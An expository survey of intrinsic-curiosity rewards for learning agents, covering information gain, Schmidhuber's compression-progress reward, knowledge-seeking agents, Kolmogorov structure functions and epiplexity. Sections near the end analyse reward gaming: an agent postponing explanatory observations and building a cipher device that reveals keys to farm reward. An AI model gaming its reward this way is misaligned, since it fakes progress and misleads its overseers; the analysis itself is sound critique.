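An experimenter has to choose before seeing the result, so the relevant quantity is the average gain over all possible results, each weighted by its current probability. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, derive the standard result that this average is the mutual information between the result and the true hypothesis, which is

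expected gain = uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty that would remain if the true hypothesis were known

Uncertainty here means the average number of bits an ideal code needs to report the result, as in the horse race of the first section.

Suppose two theories, A and B, are equally likely, and an experimenter can afford one of three experiments, each with two possible results.

| Experiment | Probability of a positive result under A | Under B | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty if the true theory were known | Expected gain |
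|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin both theories call fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Check something both theories are sure of | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test a point on which they disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

In the last experiment, a positive result has an overall probability of one half, like heads on the coin. But if it occurs, the probability of theory A rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of theory B falls to 0.1. The information gain is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits, and a negative result gives the same gain in favour of B. If a controller were rewarded for surprise in Shannon's sense, the expected reward would be the same for this experiment as for the coin, since both have 1 bit of uncertainty.

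The two causal theories of the barometer in the previous section predict the same passive observations, so another day of watching has an expected information gain of zero. Setting the needle low by hand can distinguish them, because a storm then has a probability of 0.9 if the reading causes the weather and 0.5 if it does not. If the theories start out equally likely, the first day of this experiment has an expected gain of about 0.15 bits.

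Valerii Fedorov's *Theory of Optimal Experiments* (1972) addresses the related problem of where to take the next measurement to estimate a model's parameters as precisely as possible. To estimate the slope of a straight line, for instance, one should measure at the two ends of the range and not in the middle. Work in this tradition, as Schmidhuber describes it, typically looks one measurement ahead and assumes that all measurements require equal resources. An agent in the world has a harder problem, because it may have to travel for some time before it can make an informative observation, and what it can observe next depends on what it has just done.

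### Information gain in a world with chance (1995)

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, combined Fedorov's aim with Q-learning. Their agent's world has a fixed number of states. In each state the agent can take any of several actions, and each action leads to the various next states with fixed probabilities that the agent does not know. An "experiment" is one action in one state. The agent estimates each probability as the fraction of times the experiment has led to that next state.

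The reward is how much an observation changes the agent's estimates of the probability of each next state. Storck and colleagues proposed three ways to measure this: the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the change in their entropy (the uncertainty about the next state), and the relative entropy between the new and old estimates. All three tend to shrink as the agent repeats an action in the same state. Suppose the action has led to each of two states five times. One more observation moves the estimates from 1/2 each to 6/11 and 5/11, a total change of about 0.09. After 50 observations of each state, one more changes them by a total of only about 0.01.

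The smaller of the two test worlds had ten states and ten actions. In states 1 to 9, nine of the actions did nothing and the tenth moved the agent to the next state. In state 10, every action sent the agent to a random state, each with probability 1/10. The table gives the total distance between the estimated and true probabilities.

| Experiments performed | Random exploration | Reward for entropy change | Reward for probability change |
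|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 | 65.49 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| 65,536 | 2.03 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The curious agents did far worse than random exploration at first, caught up at about 8,000 experiments, and by 65,536 had better estimates than random exploration reached with four times as many. Their advantage came from state 10, the only place where much remained to be learned. An agent that acts at random gets there once every 46 steps on average, while one that always takes the direct route needs 5.5.

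The larger world has 100 states and 100 actions arranged in the same way, and the corresponding figures are 4,951 steps and 50.5. Random exploration needed 1.6 billion experiments to bring the total entropy of its estimates to 459, close to the true value of 460.5. The curious agent needed 26 million, about 60 times fewer.

The slow start is probably due to a defect in the reward as well as the time Q-learning needs. In the 1995 formulas, an experiment's first trial brings no reward because there is no earlier estimate to compare it with. If the result is always the same, later trials bring no reward either. The agent is therefore rewarded only where outcomes are random. It gets nothing for learning that an action always has the same effect, although this is the most useful kind of knowledge, and it tries such actions only by accident.

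This agent will watch a noisy television for a long time, because each flicker slightly improves its estimate of how often the screen is white. But the reward falls with every look, and eventually almost anything else will give more reward. This seems reasonable, since the frequencies are something to learn about static, and they were what the agent had to learn in state 10. By Rissanen's rule, the value of that knowledge in bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of looks.

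Schmidhuber's later papers describe the 1995 reward as the relative entropy between the agent's probabilities before and after an observation. Relative entropy was one of three proposed measures, but the published results come from the other two, which worked best. Storck and colleagues expected the choice to matter little, because all three measures shrink at the same rate. They acknowledged that random exploration is a weak baseline and suggested comparisons with better methods. In further experiments with external rewards, curiosity helped the agent collect reward in one world but slowed it down in another.

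### Two programs that bet (1997)

An agent that only counts how often one state follows another will never find the rule behind the digits of pi, so in 1997 Schmidhuber replaced the tables of counts with programs. The new system had two modules, which he calls the left brain and the right brain. Each could write programs in a universal programming language, with loops and subroutines, and these programs could also modify the module that wrote them.

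One module proposes an experiment by writing a program and predicting its result. The program may act on the outside world or only do a calculation on stored numbers. The other module can decline the bet or accept it by making a contrary prediction. If it accepts, the system runs the program, checks the result, and transfers reward from the loser to the winner.

Suppose one module has learned that a certain program always prints an even number, while a second module still treats the last digit as random. The first module wins whenever the second bets on an odd number. Eventually the second learns to decline the bet or make the same prediction, and the discovery brings no more reward. Each module then has to look for something the other can't yet predict.

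Such a system has little incentive to seek out noise. If the two modules bet on a coin toss, each wins half the time, so neither gains on average, and the toss takes time. The learning algorithm judged each module by its reward per unit of time, so a program that ran for long without winning anything lowered the module's score. This was the first of the four designs to penalize computation time, and its modules could also learn when learning was worth the time it took.

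Schmidhuber reports that in the experiments the system went through several stages of development, both with and without external reward, and built more complicated programs out of simpler ones. These results are harder to assess than the earlier ones because they describe how the system developed and don't include a learning speed to compare with random search. Schmidhuber thought future versions should use a stronger learning algorithm.

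The bets also have a weakness in principle. As Schmidhuber says, what counts as new for one module depends on what its opponent already knows. If both modules make the same wrong prediction, they don't bet, and neither has any incentive to correct it. One module's gain is also the other's loss, so the total reward is always zero and can't be used to measure how much the system as a whole has learned.

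Later researchers kept the idea of disagreement but dropped the betting. They train several models on the same data and send the agent where the models' predictions differ most. This is close to the formula for expected gain, since well-trained models will all give a fair coin a probability of one half and will differ only where the data do not yet determine the answer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that spreading curiosity over several models or players does not remove the basic difficulty, because each still has to predict where progress is possible.

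### Planning several experiments ahead

Some of the most informative experiments need preparation that yields no information itself. Suppose an agent has two steps left. It can make an observation worth 0.1 bits at each step, or it can spend the first step opening a laboratory and the second running the 0.53-bit experiment from the table. An agent that looks only one step ahead takes the 0.1 bits.

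Sun and colleagues worked out the best policy for an agent that knows how many steps it has left. They call the expected total gain from an action its curiosity value:

curiosity value of an action = expected gain from it now + average, over its possible results, of the curiosity value of the best next action

The agent calculates curiosity values backwards from the last step. With one step left, an action's curiosity value is its expected information gain. With two steps left, the agent considers each action, each possible result, and the best final action after that result. Longer plans work the same way. Sun and colleagues proved that an agent that always takes the action with the highest value gains at least as much information on average as any other agent with the same prior and the same number of steps.

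The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps. If there are 2 actions and 60 possible observations, each further step multiplies the number of cases by 120. Three steps give about 1.7 million cases, ten give about 6 × 10²⁰, and fifty give about 10¹⁰⁴. Ordinary reinforcement learning can often avoid this growth because the value of being in a place does not depend on how the agent got there. A curious agent has to treat the same place with a different history as a different situation, because every observation changes what it still has to learn.

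Information gain also doesn't add up as ordinary rewards do. Suppose the experimenter runs the third experiment in the table twice and gets opposite results. The first result moves the odds between the theories from 50:50 to 90:10, a gain of 0.53 bits. The second moves them back to 50:50, which by the same formula is a further gain of 0.74 bits. The two gains add up to 1.27 bits, but the total gain is zero because the odds are the same as at the start. Expected gains, calculated before the experiments, do add up. The first run has an expected gain of 0.53 bits and the second 0.21, and the expected gain from the pair is 0.74. Sun and colleagues conclude that an agent may treat information gain as an ordinary reward when it plans, but should not add up past gains as if they measured its knowledge.

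An agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias can keep learning about it forever, because the total expected information gain grows without limit, as the logarithm of the number of tosses. If the agent's future is unlimited, every plan with enough tosses has infinite value, so the agent cannot rank these plans. Sun and colleagues therefore assume a fixed probability that the agent must leave the environment at each step, which gives distant gains less weight. They also describe an artificial world in which new sources of information become available so fast that the total is infinite even with this discounting.

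For worlds with a limited number of states, like those of the 1995 paper, they found a practical shortcut. The agent plans as if its current estimates were correct and would not change during the plan, which leaves an ordinary planning problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The agent takes one step, updates its estimates, and plans again. The expected gain from an experiment is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times it has been tried, while the limit on the shortcut's error is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest number of trials for any experiment. Doubling the trials of every experiment therefore roughly halves the expected gains but cuts the limit on the error to a quarter. Provided the agent can get from any state to any other, its plans become nearly optimal in the long run. The proof guarantees less about the early stages, when the agent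 has tried few experiments and good planning would help it most.

Their test world had two clusters of five states, with random transitions inside each cluster, joined by a corridor of 50 states with deterministic transitions. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the planning agent travelled back and forth between the clusters and gained information fastest, especially early on. An agent that took the action with the highest immediate expected gain also visited both clusters. The agent that acted at random had great trouble crossing the corridor, since a random walk takes on the order of 2,500 steps to cover that distance.

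The fourth agent used Q-learning with information gain as its reward, essentially the 1995 method, and never left the cluster where it started. After a few attempts it had nothing left to learn about entering the corridor, so the reward for entering it dropped almost to zero, while the cluster continued to give small rewards. The 1995 worlds had not exposed this failure because they contained only one source of reward. Q-learning learns the value of an action from past rewards, which are poor predictors of future rewards when rewards disappear as the agent learns. An agent that calculates expected gain from its own uncertainty can recognize that the far cluster is still unexplored, provided its hypotheses specify that there are states it has not tried.

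### Knowledge-seeking agents

Sun and colleagues' agent depends on a family of possible worlds its designer chose. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter removed that restriction in 2013 with an agent that considers every computable environment. Each environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations, possibly randomly. Shorter programs get higher prior probability, as in Solomonoff's theory. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in.

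Hutter had earlier combined Solomonoff's prior with external reward in a theoretical agent called AIXI. As Schmidhuber describes it, AIXI takes the first action of the sequence that maximizes reward up to some horizon, averaged over all the environments that remain possible. Such an agent explores only if exploring would increase its expected reward, so it may settle for a reliable source of reward and leave the rest of its environment unexplored. A knowledge-seeking agent replaces the external reward with information gain, so it chooses actions only for what it expects to learn from them.

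Orseau's first version, published in 2011, was for worlds without chance and sought observations to which its prior gave a low probability. In such worlds this amounts to seeking information, because every theory predicts each result with certainty. The second term in the formula for expected gain is therefore zero, and all uncertainty about a result comes from not knowing which theory is true. But if the world contains a fair coin, the same agent will toss it forever, as the 1990 controller would. The 2013 agent uses the full formula, and Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that it does not treat noise as information. They also proved that it eventually learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions it expects to lead into a trap, because an agent that can't get out has nothing more to learn.

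An agent of this kind can expect to learn at most the entropy of its prior. With two equally likely theories, its expected gain from all possible experiments together is at most 1 bit, and with 1,024 equally likely rules it is at most 10 bits. If each environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus its program length, the entropy is infinite, so the theory again needs a horizon, a discount, or a prior that favours short programs more strongly.

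The agent uses Solomonoff's prior, which is incomputable, and the computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially, so it can serve only as a definition of ideal curiosity. That definition also leaves out part of what scientists do. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that information gain does not usually take account of how many bits the model itself needs. It also doesn't reward discoveries made by thinking about old data. Suppose somebody has had the first million binary digits of pi on file for a year and then recognises them. The information gain is zero, because no new observation has arrived and an ideal Bayesian would have given the right program nearly all the weight long before. But the million-bit file can now be compressed to the length of a short program, and Schmidhuber's later reward, compression progress, is meant to count that kind of saving.

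## Schmidhuber's compression-progress reward, step by step

Compression progress is the number of bits an agent saves by encoding the same history with an improved compressor instead of the old one. In the procedure Schmidhuber set out in 2008, an artificial agent stores its history, tries to compress it, receives a reward proportional to the bits saved, and learns to choose actions that bring more such rewards. He specifies what the agent should pursue but leaves the compressor and learning algorithm to the designer.

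### Storing everything

The history contains every observation, action and reward since the agent began. Schmidhuber wants the agent to keep all of it in raw form, because it is the agent's only evidence about the world. The agent also needs the old records so that laws it discovers later can shorten them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that a new observation can be valuable chiefly because it makes older data shorter to describe. The Rosetta Stone, for example, carries only a short decree, but it helped scholars decipher inscriptions that had puzzled them for centuries.

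Schmidhuber argues that storing all raw data is realistic even for a human brain. He assumes 10 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each and up to 6 bits per synapse, and he sets aside half of that capacity for raw data, which gives 300 trillion bits. Over a lifetime of 3 billion seconds, that allows about 100,000 bits per second, roughly what a film of reasonable quality needs. The calculation shows that a brain might have room for such a record, but not that brains keep one.

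### Measuring a compressor

In the 2008 paper a compressor is a program p that reproduces the whole history h, and its score C is its length in bits:

C(p, h) = l(p)

A lower score is better. The lowest possible score is essentially the Kolmogorov complexity of the history, which no program can compute in general. Schmidhuber thinks this matters little, because it means only that a limited compressor will miss some patterns. The controller gets no reward from those patterns and learns to ignore them, as it would noise.

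In his 2010 overview, the score is the number of bits needed to specify a predictor plus the number needed to encode the deviations from its predictions, as in a two-part code. A predictor therefore gains nothing by memorising the history. On the 50 readings of the earlier example, the law of free fall scores 206.5 bits, while a program that contains the readings scores at least 600.

Schmidhuber also gives a version that takes running time into account, using the same trade-off as Levin's search:

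C(p, h) = l(p) + log₂(running time of p on h)

An agent with this measure earns 1 bit for making its program twice as fast. It can therefore make progress even on data whose shortest program it already has, for instance by replacing the very slow series for pi with a better formula. But ordinary gains in speed bring little reward. Cutting a calculation from a year to nine hours makes it about a thousand times faster and earns about 10 bits, less than dropping a single 12-bit parameter from a law.

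### Paying for the bits saved

After each round of learning, the intrinsic reward is the old compressor's score minus the new one's, on the same history:

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

Suppose an agent has three records and its compressor works on each for three rounds. The scores include the bits for the compressor itself.

| Source | Bits at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Rewards |
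|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Patterned source | 1,000 | 400 | 250 | 250 | 600, 150, 0 |

The agent earns 750 bits from the patterned source and nothing from the other two. The rewards also depend on the agent. An agent that already knew the pattern would earn nothing, because it would need only 250 bits from the beginning. An agent whose compressor could never find the pattern would also earn nothing.

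Schmidhuber insists on scoring both compressors on the same data. Suppose the agent has compressed the patterned record to 250 bits and then observes 1,000 bits of noise. Its whole history now takes 1,250 bits. Comparing that total with the earlier 250 bits would give a reward of −1,000, and almost any new observation would count as a loss.

If progress were measured by comparing percentages, the agent would seem to make great progress by sitting in a dark room. At 250 bits, the patterned record takes up 25 percent of its original length. If the agent then spends time in the dark, it adds 1,000 raw bits that compress to 10, and the figure for the whole history falls to 13 percent. Scoring the old and new compressors on the longer history gives a reward of zero, because each takes 260 bits.

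An old compressor that predicts one observation at a time can be run on new data. If it is instead a program that prints a fixed record and stops, the agent can extend it by appending the later data uncompressed.

As in the 1991 design, the difference is negative when learning makes the compressor worse, so forgetting a pattern and relearning it earns no net reward. Schmidhuber allows other ways of comparing the two scores, but rewarding improvements while ignoring losses would remove this protection.

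### Waiting for the reward

In the simplest version the agent learns something after every observation and receives its reward at once. Scoring a compressor on the whole history takes longer as the history grows, so Schmidhuber lets the compressor and the controller run separately. The compressor repeats the following cycle:

1. Take a copy of the history so far.
2. Score the current compressor on that copy.
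3. Train on the copy, in the hope of finding a better compressor.
4. Score the new compressor on the same copy.
5. Send the difference to the controller as a reward.

Meanwhile the controller continues to act, and new observations are left for the next cycle. Suppose an agent acts and observes once per second and can check a thousand old observations per second. After a year it has about 31.5 million observations. Scoring two compressors on all of them takes about 17.5 hours, not counting time for learning. By then the controller has taken another 63,000 actions, and it has to work out which earlier actions earned the reward. The reward is also a single number that may combine the results of many experiments. Schmidhuber suggests telling the controller when each evaluation begins, which narrows the search but leaves most of the difficulty.

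The systems Schmidhuber and his colleagues built between 1990 and 2002 avoided the delay by looking at only part of the history and doing a constant amount of work per step. These agents can react quickly, but they may get no reward for an idea that explains something they saw long ago.

The controller aims for the largest expected total reward over the rest of its life:

expected future reward = E [ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) ], given the history up to time t

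Here T is the end of the agent's life, and each r combines the intrinsic reward with any external reward, in the simplest case by adding them. To add them, the designer has to choose an exchange rate between bits and, say, food.

A good controller has to anticipate that the rewards from a source will run out. After earning 600 and then 150 bits from the patterned source, a controller that predicted the average of its past rewards would expect another 375, but the next round brings none. Schmidhuber acknowledges that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee the best behaviour when rewards shrink like this. Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise the related problem that an agent has to decide where to work beforehand but can measure its progress only after doing the work.

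### Beauty, interestingness and discovery

Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define three everyday terms. The subjective beauty of data is their simplicity for a particular observer at a particular time. The 2008 paper mistakenly makes beauty proportional to the number of bits the observer needs to encode the data. White noise would then be more beautiful than a simple pattern, and learning the pattern would make it less beautiful. His examples require the opposite. For instance, he argues that an observer who stores faces as deviations from a typical face will find a face more beautiful if it deviates less and so takes fewer bits.

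Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, a web page summarising the theory, gives the correct sign. For data D and an observer O at time t,

beauty B(D, O(t)) = −(number of bits O needs to encode D at time t)

interestingness I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1))

The beauty of the patterned source rises from −1,000 to −400 and then to −250, where it stays. Its interestingness is 600, then 150, then 0. By the end, the source is boring to this observer, even though its beauty is at its highest.

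By this definition, a dark room, which scores −10, is more beautiful than almost any painting. Schmidhuber avoids this conclusion by comparing only patterns that the observer considers comparable, such as two faces or two proofs of the same theorem. The restriction is sensible, but it doesn't explain how observers decide what is comparable. He extends the account to art and jokes. He thinks people enjoy them because they discover a pattern they had not noticed, such as the link between a punch line and what came before it.

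Schmidhuber defines a discovery as an unusually large saving but sets no threshold. The size of the saving depends on how much data the observer has already collected. The law of free fall saves 393.5 bits on the 50 readings in the earlier example. On 500 readings of the same kind it saves 4,421 bits, which would make the same discovery about eleven times as large.

This gives an agent a reason to learn late. If it finds the law after 50 readings and then takes 450 more, the later readings are short to encode from the moment they arrive, so they bring no further progress. If it finds the law only after all 500, it earns eleven times as much and ends with the same law and the same record. In general, an agent's lifetime intrinsic reward comes to

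total reward = bits the data took when they arrived − bits they take at the end

The controller can't directly slow the compressor's learning, and an agent that finishes early can use the time to learn something else. But the controller chooses the observations, so it can collect large amounts of puzzling data and postpone the observation that explains them.

### Two ideal controllers

Schmidhuber first uses AIXI to describe how well a controller could do with unlimited computing power. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent that averages over every computable environment. Its reward here is saved bits, though the compressor itself stays limited and computable.

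AIXI's average reward approaches the best possible in any class of environments where a single way of behaving can achieve this in all of them. Environments with fatal traps don't meet this condition. For example, if one of two doors kills the agent and nothing shows which, no way of behaving is safe in both possible environments. A more basic limit is that AIXI is incomputable, because it relies on Solomonoff's predictions. Hutter's computable version, AIXI(t,l), considers only programs up to a length l and running time t, but each extra bit of permitted length doubles the computation, and Schmidhuber describes the possible slowdown as "huge".

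His other candidate is his Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that doing so now will yield more expected future reward than continuing to search for other changes. It starts with an ordinary learning method, a procedure that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, code and goal. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is the best one available and cannot leave the machine stuck at a local optimum.

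A Gödel machine may take a very long time to find a proof that a rewrite is useful, because proving that a new learning method will save more bits in a poorly understood world is much harder than trying it out. Schmidhuber replies that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find one either. But engineers often adopt a method because it did better in tests, without proof that it will continue to do so. A Gödel machine could do the same only if its axioms allowed it to turn test results into a proof about expected reward.

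Both designs build in curiosity. An ideal agent that cared only about external reward would not need this, because it would work out for itself when learning about the world is useful. Schmidhuber argues that real agents have limited computing time and may go a long while without external reward, so a built-in drive to learn saves them from having to discover the value of learning.

### Does it describe science?

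This answer depends on Schmidhuber's explicit assumption that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve problems. He has a good argument for the claim about prediction, since a short description usually relies on something that repeats. But the argument, like Solomonoff's theorem, holds only if the regularity continues.

The second half is weaker, because an agent can spend years compressing records that have no bearing on any problem it will face, and some experiments are dangerous. Schmidhuber sets this danger aside. He reports that his group's experiments showed curiosity can speed up the collection of external reward, but he allows that it may be useless in some environments.

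The account also has no way to rank subjects by importance, since every saved bit counts the same. At 100,000 bits per second, ten hours of visual experience take 3.6 billion bits. An agent that saved 1 percent of them by learning to encode the texture of its carpet and walls better would receive a reward of 36 million bits. That is over 90,000 times what the law of free fall saves on 50 readings. Schmidhuber could answer that the laws of motion also shorten the visual record, because it is full of moving objects. But that answer applies much less to laws about rare particles or distant galaxies, which hardly affect what anyone sees.

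General relativity is a hard case for the compression-progress reward, even within physics. It explained the extra rotation of Mercury's orbit, but a Newtonian could have covered that by adding one number, about 43 arcseconds per century, which takes perhaps ten bits. Einstein's theory therefore saved very little on the orbital records of 1915, and its equations may have taken more bits than that to state. Later measurements of the bending of starlight and the slowing of clocks by gravity confirmed the theory. But a physicist who had already adopted it could encode those measurements briefly when they arrived, so they brought almost no compression progress. Successful predictions of this kind therefore earn almost no reward, although scientists prize them more than almost anything else.

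In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks proposes weighting the saved bits by the importance of the data. People care about faces and personal relationships before knowing how compressible these are, and he argues that even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience. Weights would bring the theory closer to what people study. But much of the explanation would then depend on the weights, and someone would still have to explain why a disease matters more than a carpet. External reward could serve the same purpose, with the same drawback.

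Nobody can set the weights for new concepts in advance. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, count a concept as productive if it passes two tests. It must save more bits across a family of problems than it takes to define, and it must make some problem solvable within a search limit that was previously too small. If a concept takes 100 bits to define and saves 5 on each problem, it passes the first test from the 21st problem onwards. Compression progress can reward that saving, but Cao and Yang argue that it cannot measure how much a concept will matter for questions that nobody can yet formulate. Concepts such as entropy and the gene owed much of their value to theories and experiments that scientists could not have described without them.

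Looks also doubts that people maximise total progress as Schmidhuber's controller does. Psychologists have found that people and many animals value a reward r that is t steps away at roughly r/(1 + t). Suppose a scientist can save 150 bits by publishing a partial result on one day or 250 by waiting until the next. Ten days beforehand, she values these options at 13.6 and 20.8, so she plans to wait. When the day comes, she values them at 150 and 125, so she publishes the partial result. Looks infers that people prefer activities that ration their rewards, even if the total is smaller. His argument counts against the theory as a description of people, but not as advice for a rational agent.

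### Puzzles an agent makes for itself

The formula for total reward favours data that take many bits to encode on arrival and few at the end, and an agent could manufacture such data. In *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 lecture published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls making this objection to Schmidhuber after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology. Schmidhuber had proposed compression progress as a goal for advanced AI, expecting it to produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that an agent would earn more reward by building a device that encrypts a simple stream of 0s and 1s and then reveals the key.

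Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like noise, and a limited compressor needs a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the compressor can replace the stream with the key, a decryption program and the instruction to print a million zeros. If the decryption program takes 5,000 bits, the agent earns a reward of about 995,000 bits. The device then switches to a new key. The agent already has the decryption program, so it earns about a million bits in the second round and in every later one.

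The safeguard against noise-seeking doesn't help here, because these data do become compressible. The agent makes record progress in every round, but after the first round all it learns about the world is a series of random keys.

Looks discusses a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk made in 2009, using a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Looks's partial reply assumes a seed of n bits and a sequence of 2^n bits. An agent that knows the generator but not the seed could write a program that stores roughly the first n bits of the sequence, tries every seed until one reproduces them, and then prints the rest. This program is about as long as one that contains the seed. If running time is ignored, the sequence was never hard to compress, and seeing the seed earns no reward. If running time counts logarithmically, as in Levin's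 measure, the seed saves only about log₂ n bits, or about 4 bits for a 20-bit seed and a sequence of about a million bits.

The saving is that small because printing so long a sequence already takes about as many steps as there are seeds. With a 256-bit key and a million-bit stream, trying every key takes more than 2^256 steps, while decrypting with the known key takes about 2^20. Revealing the key then saves roughly 240 bits even for an ideal compressor that counts time in this way, and a new key will save about as much again. In any case, as Looks says, the theory is meant for agents with limited resources, which can't try every key, so revealing it can save them the full million bits.

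His own remedy is again to weight the data, giving no reward for compressing pseudorandom sequences. This stops the puzzles a designer has thought of, but *unforeseen maximum*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, warns that after a penalty rules out one trick, the agent's next-best option is often a similar one. An agent forbidden to use ciphers might shuffle a long text and then reveal the order, or generate a complicated picture and then reveal the program that drew it.

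A better repair would be to reward only savings that carry over to fresh data. After the first round, neither the old compressor nor the new one can shorten a stream encrypted with an unknown key, so the reward would be zero. But this would also remove the reward for some real science. A geologist who realises that a single asteroid impact explains a thin layer of metal-rich clay at sites around the world has learned about one past event. The explanation shortens many records but may do little to compress other kinds of data. The repair also no longer scores compressors on the agent's own history, so someone would have to decide which fresh data to use.

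Schmidhuber did not intend curiosity to be an agent's only motive, and a large enough external reward could draw the agent away from its device. That depends on how the two rewards are weighted, since a million bits per round will outweigh most other rewards if the agent simply adds them. A defender could also say that no agent built so far would think of the trick. This is reasonable for a simple robot, but less so as controllers improve. AIXI combined with a limited compressor is the worst case, because it would consider every such device and choose the one that its own compressor found hardest to see through.

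## Predicting where further regularity will be found

An agent can measure its compression progress only after doing the work, but a scientist has to decide beforehand which puzzle to spend another year on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether an agent's progress on some data so far indicates how much more regularity it will find there. Their answer relies on older mathematics that divides the description of a string into structure and noise.

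### Structure and noise

Kolmogorov proposed this division in the 1970s. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, explain it with models that are simply finite sets of strings. A description of x first states a set A that contains x, which takes K(A) bits. It then says which member of the set x is, which takes log₂ of the number of members. Kolmogorov's structure function h gives the shortest possible second part when the model may take up to i bits:

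h(i) = min { log₂(size of A) : A contains x and K(A) ≤ i }

Suppose x consists of 1,000 coin tosses followed by 1,000 zeros. The table gives four models of x. The figures of 20 and 30 bits for the simplest two are rough guesses.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 2,000 bits | 20 | 2,000 | 2,020 |
| Those that end in 1,000 zeros | 30 | 1,000 | 1,030 |
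| Those that also begin with the first 500 tosses | 530 | 500 | 1,030 |
| x alone | 1,030 | 0 | 1,030 |

Mentioning the zeros adds 10 bits to the model and saves 1,000, which Schmidhuber would call a discovery. After that, each bit added to the model shortens the rest of the description by exactly one bit, because it only moves the result of a coin toss from one part to the other. Sophistication, a measure Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, is the length of the shortest model that gives a string its lowest total description length. Here it is about 30 bits, and the other 1,000 bits of the description are noise.

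A string of coin tosses has very low sophistication, and so do the first million digits of pi, since a short program generates them. Vereshchagin and Shen show that far more structured strings exist. For some, the only models that improve on "all strings of this length" are long enough to state the string outright. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that, by a theorem of Chaitin's, a given set of axioms cannot prove that any particular string has a sophistication above some limit, which is often only a few thousand bits.

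Highly structured strings are also rare. Suppose a program uses random bits to print a string of n bits. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that the probability that the string has no good model of α bits or fewer is at most 2^(−α), up to a factor that is a power of n.

Like Kolmogorov complexity, the structure function is incomputable, though a program can approximate it from above, as *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) notes. Someone who has found no improvement for a while therefore can't tell whether only noise is left or whether the next drop needs a longer model.

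### Structure that takes long to compute

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett published a measure of a message's value based on computing time instead of model length. His example is an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting conditions, but it saves its owner from having to calculate the positions. In a passage that Vereshchagin and Shen quote, Bennett describes this value as "the amount of mathematical or other work plausibly done by its originator".

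Bennett first considered defining a string's depth as the running time of its shortest program. Suppose that program has 100 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while a program of 101 bits prints the same string in a thousand steps. A one-bit difference in length would then make the depth a trillion instead of a thousand. His final definition allows a margin of s bits, so a string's logical depth is the shortest running time of any program that prints it and can't be compressed by s bits or more. A program that contains the digits of pi and simply prints them is fast, but it doesn't count because a much shorter program could generate it.

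A related curve gives the shortest description available for each amount of computing time:

K^t(x) = min { length of p : p prints x within t steps }

The shortest program that outputs a million binary digits of pi within time t is about a million bits long until t is large enough for a program to calculate the digits. The minimum length then drops to the length of that program. For a deep string, the minimum length still drops at very large t.

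This curve and the structure function carry nearly the same information if time is measured in Busy Beaver numbers. The Busy Beaver number BB(i) is the longest time that any program of i bits can run before it stops. Vereshchagin and Shen show that if a model of i bits gives x a total description of i + j bits, then a program of about i + j bits prints x within about BB(i) steps, and the reverse also holds. The first direction holds because a computer can start from the model, list all its members, and run short programs until each member has appeared. The model determines how long this takes, so it can't take much longer than the longest run of a program of about i bits. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) similarly shows that a string's logical depth is roughly the Busy Beaver number of its sophistication.

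These numbers grow faster than any function a computer can calculate. A common version counts the internal states of a Turing machine instead of bits. In that version, the longest runs for one to five states take 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. The number for six states is too large to write out.

### What a limited observer can learn

Sophistication assumes an observer with unlimited computing time, so it is a poor guide for real observers. For example, a program of about 5,000 bits that contains the key can quickly print the million-bit stream from the previous section's encrypting device. The stream is therefore simple by all the measures so far, but it looks like noise to anyone without the key.

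In January 2026 Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure for such observers, which they call epiplexity, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and find the program P that minimises

length of P + average of −log₂ P(X)

The length of this best program is the epiplexity, which measures structure. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures noise. If the law of free fall is the best program for the 50 readings of the falling ball, their epiplexity is the 54 bits of the law and its parameters, and their time-bounded entropy is the 152.5 bits of deviations. The average covers everything the source might produce, so there is no benefit to including the key to one particular stream in the program. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity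 and nearly the maximum entropy for any observer limited to polynomial time.

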